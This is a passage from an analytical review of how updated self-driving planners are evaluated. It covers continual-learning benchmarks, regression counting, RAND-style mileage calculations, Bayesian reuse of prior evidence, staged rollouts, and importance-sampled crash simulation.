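Many of PlanTF's results in individual scenarios also changed, even though its BWT was near zero. BWT compares the planner's result just after learning a group with its result at the end, which gives 576 comparisons across the 12 runs. Between those two points, PlanTF lost 116 passes and gained 117, so about two in five outcomes changed while the pass rate barely moved.

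The balance of gained and lost passes was much worse when measured against the deployed model. Over 12 runs of 56 scenarios each, PlanTF lost 146 passes and gained 56. In the main run with full fine-tuning, each of the 32 scenarios that the deployed model passed was failed by at least one of the seven later versions.

Some of this change is noise from training. Two final PlanTF models trained by the same method with different seeds disagreed on between 4 and 13 of the 56 scenarios. With projection, the two models disagreed on 13 scenarios, while the main run's final model differed from the deployed model on 12. A count of regressions should therefore be compared with the number that a change of seed alone would produce. This comparison helps to show whether the training method is at fault, but the regressions matter even if it isn't, because the company releases one particular model and passengers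 are exposed to its failures.

Pass counts can also miss smaller losses. In the main run, Diffusion Planner with replay lost one pass and gained two. Its average score rose by 0.005, but its score fell in 32 of the 56 scenarios and rose in only 7. Only 8 of the falls and 4 of the rises were larger than 0.05. A few larger gains outweighed many small losses in the average, which may be why the same model did worse than the deployed one on the larger panel.

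### How much is due to the training recipe?

To find out how much of the loss came from learning in sequence, Li and colleagues also trained the same deployed models on all seven groups mixed together, using the same number of samples. PlanTF with full fine-tuning had a final score of 0.258 after sequential training and 0.480 after joint training. For Diffusion Planner with adapters, the scores were 0.318 and 0.822. But no jointly trained model had a higher closed-loop score than its deployed model. Learning in sequence therefore accounts for much of the loss, but it does not explain why training on over 400,000 samples of human driving brought no improvement.

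Part of the answer may be that the samples contained little that was new to the planners. Nearly half came from two groups containing kinds of scenes that PlanTF had already trained on, and 5.6% were exact copies of its training samples. The published Diffusion Planner had also been trained on nuPlan recordings.

The first update used one of PlanTF's familiar groups, yet full fine-tuning lowered PlanTF's score by 0.217. Later updates caused no further measurable loss. Because the planner got worse by training on more of the same kind of data, the problem lies in the training rather than in forgetting. Normalisation statistics, which caused a lot of trouble in AR-TTA's tests, may have contributed, since full fine-tuning let them change. The adapter methods kept them fixed, and their loss in the first update was only 0.075, too small to distinguish from chance.

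A diagnostic test of Diffusion Planner suggests that the training objective is also at fault. The team trained adapters on the first group only, at three learning rates. Training is meant to reduce the error in removing noise from a path. On recordings kept out of training, that error fell by 13% to 17%, but the error of the finished paths rose by 0.79 to 0.97 metres. The same pattern appeared on the training data, so memorisation alone doesn't explain it. In closed-loop tests on 640 scenarios of the same kind as the first group, passes fell from 571 to 557.

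One possible cause is that the updated versions used the raw weights. The published Diffusion Planner uses a running average of its weights during training, which smooths out short-term fluctuations, and the team didn't test whether keeping the average would have helped. They also took the last version from each round of training instead of choosing the best one on validation data, and used the same training settings throughout. A company would normally tune all of this, and it could also replay data from the model's original training.

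The 18 additional runs with LoRA came closest to showing an improvement. Four of the final models scored higher than their deployed model, by at most 0.022, and one PlanTF model with LoRA and replay rose from 0.557 to 0.593 in reactive traffic. These gains are too small for a 56-scenario panel to confirm, and ContinualDrive did not run the LoRA models on the larger test. Still, the gains make it harder to conclude that updates of this kind can never help.

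ContinualDrive appears to give strong evidence about evaluation and much weaker evidence about updating. It proves by example that a worse planner can pass on open-loop error and BWT, but it doesn't show that a well-tuned update would fail.

### Limits of the test

Both planners receive correct positions for the surrounding road users. On a real car, an update to the perception network could change the positions the planner receives, and an unchanged planner might then drive differently. The benchmark can't detect such regressions, including the missed rocks described in the previous section.

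ContinualDrive also sorted existing recordings by type of scene, so its groups don't represent successive months of driving. CLAD-C, by contrast, keeps its objects in the order a car met them. A company that collects a mixture of scenes each month might never train on 100,000 samples from a single group, so it might avoid the worst collapse. Order had a real effect in this experiment, but the size of that effect may be a poor guide to ordinary fleet updates.

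PlanTF fails 43% of the core scenarios in this study, so no one would put it on the road. The scenarios are also a narrow sample of driving. The 64 in the core panel come from 16 vehicles on nine days, and 28 of them come from a single day. The team used the same pool of recordings to make design decisions and to report results, so they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

The simulated traffic is also simple. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces nuPlan's formula-driven vehicles with learned ones. It finds that rule-based planners may benefit from the simplified traffic, and that this benefit disappears when the other vehicles behave more realistically. Simplified traffic could in principle also raise or lower an updated planner's score.

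### Do any updates improve closed-loop driving?

DeLL, a method by Du, Song and colleagues (2026), addresses one of ContinualDrive's main omissions by updating a driving model that uses sensor data and testing it in closed loop in CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns. According to Li and colleagues, DeLL measures how well the model retains its success on earlier tasks. It doesn't compare the result with the model at the start of the sequence or count the cases that newly fail. It uses only one underlying model and one seed, and its main results cover only one order of tasks. DeLL can therefore show that a method preserves what a sensor-based model has learned, but not that the updated model is a better choice than the one in service.

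There is some evidence that changing a model's weights can improve closed-loop driving. Fang and colleagues found that test-time adaptation raised the overall driving score of five networks, but they tested only ten routes and used artificially damaged images. In ContinualDrive, the last update of PlanTF with plain adapters raised the score by a measurable 0.179. This gain mostly recovered losses from earlier updates, and the planner still scored 0.150 below the deployed model.

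Training in closed loop seems a more promising way to get real gains, because a planner that imitates recordings never experiences the results of its own mistakes. *CaRL* instead trains a planner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the outcome of its driving in simulation. In one version, the reward follows nuPlan's own score. *CaRL* also reports that rule-based and hybrid planners beat all the purely imitation-based ones in its nuPlan comparison. In reactive traffic, Diffusion Planner scored 10 points out of 100 below PDM-Closed, which generates several paths by rule, simulates them and picks the one with the best score. PDM-Closed chooses its paths with nearly the same formula that nuPlan uses for scoring, so the gap exaggerates how much better it would drive on a road.

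Several projects from September 2026 apply closed-loop training to models that can already drive. OPTED fine-tunes camera-based models in scenes reconstructed from real recordings, using a teacher that has more information than the model. CounterPlay lets a planner retry situations it handled badly and learn from the retries that succeed. RoXDrive uses reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator. These methods address the weakness that the imitation updates exposed, so they may well produce better planners. But Li and colleagues found none among them that tests a series of updates against the planner originally in service. Such a test matters because a method that raises a model's score once can still cause regressions when engineers apply it every month.

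### Rules for reporting an update

The study ends with seven reporting rules. Evaluators should use closed-loop results to judge whether an update is better, and open-loop error to detect collapse. They should compare each update with the deployed model, count the tests it no longer passes, and report how many results would change with a new seed. They should report the final, average and worst scores over the sequence, and repeat the experiment with several seeds and orders, including an order that is not the reverse of another. They should reserve at least one kind of driving for the tests.

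The other two rules concern disclosure. Researchers should state how much data, memory and training each method used, and whether a constraint applies to the gradient or to the actual change in the weights. They should also state what the deployed model had already seen and what each group contains, because a group's name can be misleading. The training data for ContinualDrive's pick-up and drop-off group, for example, came entirely from car parks.

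For a company, the deployed model changes with each release. Once version 2 replaces version 1, version 3 has to beat version 2. Each update could lose 0.03, too little for a small panel to detect, and after five such updates the planner would be 0.15 worse. Engineers can guard against this by also testing every candidate against a fixed older version.

The rules also don't specify how many lost passes are acceptable. Before release, someone has to examine each lost pass and judge its severity. Even a panel of 720 scenarios covers only four hours of driving, far too little to measure how often a planner causes a serious crash.

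## How much road evidence a changed system needs

Measuring how often a driving system kills someone takes far more driving than any simulator panel contains, because deaths are rare even with human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher.

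### The RAND calculation

Suppose that a system has a probability p of a death in any one mile. Its chance of completing a mile without a death is 1 − p, and its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence c that the true rate is below p, testers need a clean run so long that a system with rate p would have only a 1 − c chance of completing it:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c, so n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

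If c is 0.95 and p is the human rate of 0.0000000109, then n is about 3.0/0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event, to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
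| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes that the cars really are 20% better and that the test should have an 80% chance of showing it. The 275 million miles are a minimum. If one death occurs during the test, the same calculation gives about 435 million.

The formula uses the same factor, 1 − p, for every mile, so it assumes that the risk never changes and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions are rough even for a fixed system, since rain raises the risk for many miles in a row. An update puts the first assumption in serious doubt, because the new version has its own p, which nobody has measured.

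Strictly, then, the mileage count restarts at zero with every release. A fleet of 3,000 cars, about the number Waymo recalled in April 2026, would cover 450,000 miles a day if each car averaged 150. It would reach 3.9 million miles in nine days, but it would need 20 months to reach the 275 million required by the test for deaths. If the company released a new version every month, no version would stay in service long enough to complete that test.

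### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Starting from zero ignores what engineers learned about the system before it went on the road. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which it updates with the test results. The resulting confidence is the probability that the failure rate is below p. RAND's 95% instead means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of such a failure-free run.

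The prior is hard to choose. Nobody can justify a complete prior distribution over failure rates as small as one in a billion, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the distribution's shape. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem with conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. Among the many priors that fit those beliefs, the method finds the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the safety claim.

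For a system that doesn't change, the analysis assumes that the assessor holds two beliefs. The assessor has confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the claim p. The assessor is also certain that the rate is no lower than some floor, because even perfect software can't prevent every death from causes such as burst tyres.

If the test produces no deaths, the least favourable prior has just two points. It puts probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the best rate that still breaks the claim. This makes the good and bad systems as alike as the beliefs allow, so clean miles do as little as possible to tell them apart. After n clean miles,

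confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In the paper's example, p is the human rate, ε is a hundredth of that rate and θ is 0.9. Reaching 95% confidence then takes 69 million clean miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If θ is 0.1 instead, it takes 476 million miles.

Fewer miles are needed because of the prior belief. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is already at least 90% sure that it is no worse than they are, and the 69 million miles raise that confidence from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a belief could rest on a separate safety system that brings the car to a safe stop and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. They acknowledge that finding evidence for beliefs this strong needs more research.

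The saving is fragile, because after a single death the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles for the same claim. The paper's example sets the floor at one death per 10¹⁵ miles. After a death, the least favourable prior moves the good system's death rate from ε down to that floor. A death at that rate would be almost impossible, so the one observed is strong evidence for the bad system.

### Before and after an update

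To reuse the old version's evidence after an update, Zhao and colleagues treat the old version's death rate X and the new version's rate Y as two unknowns. They keep the beliefs about X and add the assessor's confidence φ that the new version is no worse, or Pr(Y ≤ X) = φ. If φ is larger than 1 − θ, the least favourable prior has three points.

| Probability | Old version's rate | New version's rate |
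|---|---|---|
| θ + φ − 1 | ε | ε |
| 1 − θ | p | p |
| 1 − φ | the floor | p |

The last row describes an update that ruins an almost perfect system. Clean miles on the old version are evidence against the second row, where both versions are bad, but only clean miles on the new version are evidence against the last row.

Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no road test. With φ = 0.99, it needs 19 million miles without a death. With φ = 0.8, it needs about 177 million (the paper gives a rounded 170 million). One sentence in the paper describes this as showing that the car is 100 times safer than humans, but the calculation only covers the claim that it is as safe as they are.

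Even with an old version's good record and an 80% belief in the new version, the assessor is worse off than with no old version, because the 90% belief in the engineering goal applies only to the old version. That belief carries over to the new version through φ, and the three-point prior starts with only 70% confidence in the new version.

The result is also very sensitive to φ when φ is high. With φ = 0.99, the formula requires no road testing of a new version once the old one has driven about 93 million clean miles. A company that overstated its confidence by a few percentage points could therefore skip the road test.

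### Reusing evidence from other conditions

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) applies the same approach to a change in the surroundings. Its example is a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Adverse situations make up 14% of its driving in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones, which is the reason to believe the change is not for the worse.

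The claim to be tested is that the system fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios, each a short sequence of traffic events. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that it is no higher in the warmer season than in the colder one. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions replace about 120 in the new ones. The benefit levels off as the old evidence accumulates.

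The paper's confidence levels look too high. After 200 clean summer scenarios, it reports a minimum confidence of 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. But a prior consistent with the stated beliefs gives only 82.7% and 84.7%. That prior puts 70% on a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in both seasons, 10% on just over 1 in 1,000 in both, 10% on almost no failures in winter and just over 1 in 1,000 in summer, and 10% on certain failure in winter and 1 in 10,000 in summer. Under this prior, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones, so the paper's exchange rate is still of the right order of magnitude.

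The car's software stays the same throughout, and the paper leaves updates to future work, which is a large omission for continual learning. Weather records can show that summer has less rain, but no similar record exists of how retraining has changed a network.

### Is the new version probably no worse?

The value of φ matters enough to need its own evidence. Forgetting is a direct reason to doubt that value, since training on new data can damage abilities that the old version's clean miles depended on. In ContinualDrive, for example, none of the 24 core runs measurably improved on the deployed planner.

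*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) shows that the wording of the premise also matters. Under the version above, a very long clean record for the old system can reduce confidence in the new one. This happens because the more miles the old system drives without a death, the more likely it is to be nearly perfect, and the three-point prior links a nearly perfect old system to a bad new one.

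They remove this effect with a stronger premise, which they call unconditional improvement: the new version is no worse with probability φ, whatever the old version's true failure rate. As the old version's clean record grows without limit, the lowest possible confidence in the new version approaches

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where n now counts only the new version's clean miles. Before the new version has driven at all, this equals φ. So even a perfect history can't guarantee more confidence in an untested update than the assessor already had that the update did no harm. If φ is 0.9 and the other values are as before, the new version still has to drive 69 million clean miles to reach 95%.

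This premise is reasonable when engineers add an independent safety monitor and change nothing else, because the new system then fails only in situations where the old one would also have failed. Retraining a network doesn't guarantee this, since the retrained network may fail in situations the old one handled.

Even an unchanged monitor may protect the car less well after the driving network is retrained. Zhao and colleagues point out that the monitor's success depends on which failures the network produces, and these change as the network changes. For example, a monitor that reliably caught the old network's late braking may not catch the new network drifting out of its lane.

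The company's own history of updates is one source of evidence for φ. RAND's formula also applies to updates, which take the place of miles. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of updates do no harm, a company would need 299 harmless updates in a row, or almost 25 years of monthly releases. To be equally confident that at least 90% do no harm, it would need 29. This assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones and that the company could tell which of them did harm, which it usually couldn't if harm is measured in deaths.

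Release tests are a more practical source for φ. Suppose that 30% of candidate updates are harmful, and that the tests reject 90% of the harmful updates and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 30 harmful and 665 harmless updates pass, so φ for a released update is 96%. If the tests reject only half of the harmful updates, φ falls to 82%.

A stated φ should therefore come with an estimate of how many harmful updates the tests catch. Engineers could get one by damaging copies of the model, for instance by training them on too much highway driving, and counting how many the tests reject. The estimate would cover only the kinds of damage they thought of, and it would reveal little about harm that appears once in millions of miles unless the tests include the rare events that trigger it. Importance sampling, which simulates rare events more often than they occur, is one way to include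 them.

Keeping an update's average damage small is also not enough. The premise compares total death rates, so an update could satisfy it while making the car more dangerous near schools, as long as it made the car safer on highways.

### Gathering evidence while exposure is small

A company can also put the new version in a few cars and expand only if nothing goes wrong. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the same reasoning for aircraft. Tests before certification might cover 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million. But at certification, regulators need to be confident only about a small fleet's first few months, and those months provide evidence for the next, larger stage.

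Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this into a calculation. The simplest form begins with a probability P that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. After an amount T of driving without a mishap, the chance of a further amount kT without one is at least the smallest value, over all possible failure rates q, of

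[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^((k+1)T)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T].

The least favourable value of q describes a fault rare enough not to have appeared yet but common enough to appear soon. With P = 0.92, the chance of no mishap stays above 95% up to k = 5. The researchers call kT the confidence horizon. At k = 5, two months without a mishap would justify another ten months of driving with a fixed fleet.

The horizon is shorter for a growing fleet. If the company adds cars at a constant rate, the horizon is (√(k + 1) − 1) times the time since the fleet started, or about 1.45 times when k = 5. After five clean years, the horizon would be 7.2 years. If the company then began adding cars twice as fast, it would drop to 5.8 years.

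Nobody can claim a 92% probability that a robotaxi has no dangerous faults. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues instead assume 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres. This assumption has nearly the same effect during the first 100 car-months of a test. If a 10% chance of an accident is acceptable, k is 3. If one car then drives for a month without an accident, that justifies using three cars in the second month. If those three also have no accidents, the total of four car-months justifies using nine cars in the third.

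The same rule would let the company expand an update very quickly. A version that ran on 30 cars for a day without a mishap could go to 90 the next day, 360 the day after and all 3,000 by the fifth day. Each step carries up to a 10% risk of a mishap, and the risk over the whole expansion can approach 20%, the doubt the company started with. Staging doesn't remove that doubt, but a common fault will probably appear while few passengers are exposed.

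A staged release will usually miss rare faults. Suppose an update causes one death per 10 million miles, about nine times the human rate. Thirty cars driving 150 miles a day for a week would cover 31,500 miles, with a 0.3% chance of a death. A week without a death would therefore provide almost no evidence about the death rate, though it could reveal a car that stops for no reason or parks in the wrong place. The benefit of a staged release depends partly on what the company measures and what results make it halt the release, as in Waymo's rollout controls.

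### When the driving record is incomplete

All these formulas assume that the company knows how much its cars drove and what went wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine what happens when the record leaves out the type of failure. Their example is a safety monitor, which can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger.

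The missing detail has no effect on the result as long as the monitor makes no mistakes, but it can have a large effect after one mistake. In one case, an assessor who ignored the difference between the two types would ask for about a thousandth of the further failure-free decisions needed, under a more careful analysis, to restore 95% confidence.

This happens because a good monitor might be almost incapable of one type of failure, so a monitor that fails in that way is probably not a good one. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred, and not its type, can't draw this conclusion. If the assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that never has one type of failure, then under the careful analysis no amount of later success can restore the guarantee after a failure of that type.

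The type of failure can be hard to establish. When a monitor brakes and no incident follows, engineers must simulate what the car would have done otherwise to tell whether the braking was necessary. Records of safety-driver takeovers have a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues note that some takeovers are unnecessary, some dangerous moments go unnoticed, and drivers may become less alert as the system improves. A falling number of takeovers can therefore reflect less careful supervision.

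Clean miles can also come in clusters. Salako and Muhammad tested a model in which one outcome affects the chances of the next, as can happen when a car spends a month on easy roads. If the assessor has any doubt that outcomes are independent, a long enough clean record lowers the guaranteed confidence, because the record may reflect easy conditions more than a good system. Their main results apply only between significant software updates.

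### What pooled fleet figures show

By 2015, Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes. Trained operators were almost always on board. Kalra and Paddock describe a comparison with human drivers, which found that the cars might have fewer crashes that damaged only property, but there were too few miles to compare injuries or deaths. By 2026, Waymo was reporting more than 200 million fully autonomous miles.

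Two hundred million miles is enough to compare injury rates fairly precisely and to show a large difference clearly. At the human rates of 2013, that distance would produce about 154 reported injuries but only about two deaths. Even a fleet that drove that far without a death would fall short of RAND's 275 million miles.

Comparisons with human drivers also need care. RAND's rates cover all US roads and include motorcycles and heavy trucks, while a robotaxi fleet drives passenger cars in selected cities. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes, perhaps 60% by one estimate RAND cites, so a company that records every minor crash looks worse than it should. The human fatality rate has also fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

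Even a fair comparison with human drivers covers a mixture of software versions, most of them no longer in use. Suppose a fleet's older versions drove 195 million miles with 39 injury crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. The newest version has twice that rate and has had two injury crashes in 5 million miles. The pooled rate is 0.205, an increase of 2.5%, which is too small to notice. The newest version's own record wouldn't establish that it is worse either, because a version with the old rate would have a 26% chance of two or more injury crashes in 5 million miles.

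Steady improvement from year to year doesn't solve this because, as Zhao and colleagues argue, a downward trend in failures over many updates doesn't mean that every update is an improvement. A forecast based on the trend will keep predicting progress after a bad release until failures start to appear. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes the same point about crash statistics: a fleet that has been safer than human drivers so far may lose that advantage through one software update.

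Pooled figures are still good evidence that a company's way of developing and releasing software has produced safe versions on average, which can support a higher φ for the next one. They support it less if the company has just changed its network design, its training method or the cities it serves. Companies could make the figures more informative by publishing the miles and crashes for each major version and the date it entered service. Outsiders could then check whether injuries rose after any release, although there would still be too few deaths to do the same for them.

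## Testing rare crashes in simulation

A company can drive an update for millions of miles in simulation before it carries a passenger. This removes the danger of road testing, but if the simulated traffic is realistic, crashes are as rare in the simulator as on the road. Suppose that a car crashes in one simulated trip in a million. To estimate this rate μ to within 20% with 95% confidence, engineers need

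n = 1.96² × (1 − μ) / (0.2² × μ) ≈ 96 million trips.

Only about 96 of those trips would end in a crash. Nearly all the computing would go on trips in which nothing happened.

### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling simulates dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimate is

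crash rate = 1/n × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where c(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashed in trip i and 0 if it didn't. The ratio p/q is the weight of the trip. If a scenario is a thousand times as common in the test as on the road, each crash in it counts for a thousandth.

Suppose the car crashes only when another car cuts in sharply at close range. Such cut-ins happen in 1 in 10,000 trips, and the car crashes in 1 in 100 of those, so its crash rate is one per million trips. The engineers simulate 20,000 trips, half of them with a sharp cut-in. They see about 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one per million, and it is about as precise as the one from 96 million ordinary trips.

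The estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions of the test) as long as q is above zero for every scenario where the car could crash. A single test can still be far off if q is very small for some of those scenarios.

### Training traffic to be dangerous

Real traffic has far more variables than one cut-in. Feng, Sun and colleagues developed a way to handle them while working at the University of Michigan, described in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In their highway simulator, each surrounding car chooses one of 33 actions ten times a second: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. A model based on recordings of human drivers gives the probability of each action in ordinary driving.

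The weight of a trip is the product of p/q over all these actions. If q differed from p for every car at every moment, thousands of factors would multiply together, and a few trips with enormous weights would dominate the estimate. The team therefore leaves nearly all the traffic ordinary. At critical moments, it uses a formula to select the most threatening car and a dangerous manoeuvre for that car, and a neural network to set the probability of that manoeuvre.

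If a car would ordinarily cut in with probability 0.001 and the network raises this to 0.1, a trip gets a factor of 0.001/0.1, or 0.01, if the car cuts in and 0.999/0.9, or 1.11, if it doesn't. Every other car contributes a factor of 1.

The network is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of zero unless a trip ends in a crash, when the reward is negative and proportional to the trip's weight. The network therefore does best when the crashes most likely in ordinary traffic become common in the test and have small weights, which makes the estimate less variable. Crashes are too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning to work, so the team removes the moments when no action by the other cars would affect the chance of a crash. In the basic highway experiment, this removed 95.7% of the training trips and 99.8% of the time steps.

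Retuning such a test can make it less accurate. Feng and colleagues normally collect training data with a fixed 1% probability of the dangerous manoeuvre. When they let the network's current policy collect the data instead, the crash rate during training rose, which looked like progress. But the finished test underestimated the car's crash rate, because a network can't learn that a manoeuvre causes crashes if its policy never selects it.

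The speed-ups were large. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
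| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

These figures exclude training the traffic, which the team did on a cluster with 500 processor cores. In the first setting, the car crashed in 3.2 of every thousand tests with trained traffic, compared with 1.6 of every ten million with ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed, both overall and for each type of crash. The team also tested a second simulated car without retraining the traffic. The estimate was still accurate and took about a thousandth as many tests as with ordinary traffic, so the method can tolerate some change in the car.

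"Unbiased" here means the result agrees with the team's simulated ordinary traffic, which may differ from real traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be half what it should be. Running more trials would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The simulation also varies only the traffic and the road layout, so it can't show that an update has made the car worse in glare or snow.

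### A real car among virtual ones

For the track experiments, the team used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove on a highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on urban streets at Mcity, both in Michigan, while a computer sent it the positions of virtual cars by radio. The Lincoln braked and steered to avoid these virtual cars, and hitting one caused no damage.

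The speed-ups on the tracks aren't comparable with those in simulation, because the team used a simpler traffic model on the tracks to keep the number of tests manageable. The car also received the positions of other vehicles directly instead of detecting them, so the experiments tested planning, control and its physical response, but not perception.

Several members of the team have since extended the method into an assessment that an outside body could run without access to a company's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents an early version, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method. One half of the assessment resembles a driving-licence test, with set manoeuvres at several levels of difficulty. The other half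 estimates a crash rate by importance sampling while the car drives laps in traffic.

The simulated human drivers must also crash at a realistic rate. Each one sometimes overlooks one of the six nearest road users, and the method adjusts how often different errors occur until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. This agreement is partly a result of tuning the errors to crash statistics.

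Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the assessment to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. It passed 6 of the 14 set manoeuvres. It hit no pedestrians at crosswalks but collided in 79% of runs in which someone crossed elsewhere. In traffic it had about 3 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. With crashes this frequent, about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would have been enough to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for a much safer robotaxi.

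The roughly 3,500 laps also exposed faults that nobody had set out to test for. In one roundabout, the car planned a way around a vehicle that had edged into its path, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions relative to each other, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

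### What goes wrong after an update

Suppose the engineers in the earlier example retrain their car on extra recordings of cut-ins. The new version crashes in only 1 in 200 sharp cut-ins, half as often as before. But it has become worse at noticing pedestrians who step out from behind a parked van, which happens in 1 in 100,000 trips. The new version hits half of those pedestrians, whereas the old one hit none. The true crash rate has therefore risen from 1 to 5.5 per million trips.

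The engineers reuse their old test. The 10,000 trips with a cut-in produce about 50 crashes, which gives an estimate of 0.5 per million and a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.64. In the 10,000 ordinary trips, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van an average of 0.1 times, so there is a 95% chance that the test includes no crash of the new kind. In that case, the update looks twice as safe as the old version when it is 5.5 times as dangerous. The interval is narrow because it is calculated only from the crashes that appeared in the test.

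In the other 5% of tests, at least one pedestrian crash occurs. Each such crash has a weight of about 2, and a single one raises the estimate to about 100 per million, 18 times the true rate. Over many repetitions the estimates average 5.5 per million, but a company that runs the test once will probably get an estimate of 0.5.

The old q also biases a direct comparison in favour of the new version. It mostly samples scenarios in which the old version crashed, and almost any change to the car will prevent some of those crashes. The crashes that the change causes in other scenarios are rarely sampled.

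Reporting the two kinds of trip separately would expose the problem. The estimate for cut-ins is 0.5 crashes per million trips. By the calculation used for failure-free mileage, 10,000 ordinary trips without a crash show only that the crash rate for such trips is below 300 per million, with 95% confidence. That upper limit is 600 times the estimate the engineers were about to rely on.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure in an overtaking simulation. The researchers created dangerous traffic using a surrogate, a simple driving model that stands in for the tested car to predict where it might crash. When the surrogate drove more cautiously than the tested car, the estimated crash rate never reached the true rate, because the traffic seldom created situations that were dangerous for the tested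 car but not for the surrogate.

After an update, the old version is the obvious surrogate for the new one, but it can be wrong in the same way. Liu and colleagues instead use a model of human driving as the surrogate. The human model doesn't go out of date with each release, but it could miss failures if a retrained network struggles in situations that people handle easily.

### Retuning, mixing and searching again

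One remedy is to retune q for the new version. Yang and colleagues combined three surrogates, with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles. With equal shares of each, the test gave the correct crash rate for three different cars and needed 27 to 36 times fewer trials than ordinary traffic. When they adjusted the shares to suit each car, it needed 43 to 46 times fewer. The adjustment took 35,000 to 49,000 trials per car, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 million for the estimates themselves.

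However, the adjustment learns only from situations that at least one surrogate marks as dangerous. If all three treat the parked van as harmless, the adjustment won't find the new failure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogates need to be diverse enough to cover the tested car's dangerous situations, but nobody can check this in advance for a newly retrained network.

Mixing in ordinary scenarios guards against leaving any scenario out completely. If a share ε of the trials comes from ordinary traffic, q is at least ε × p everywhere, so no weight can exceed 1/ε. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined this mixing with a failure-predicting neural network, which they retrained after every 5,000 trials. They tested the method on two games with cooperating agents and on a simulated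 walking robot, but not on driving.

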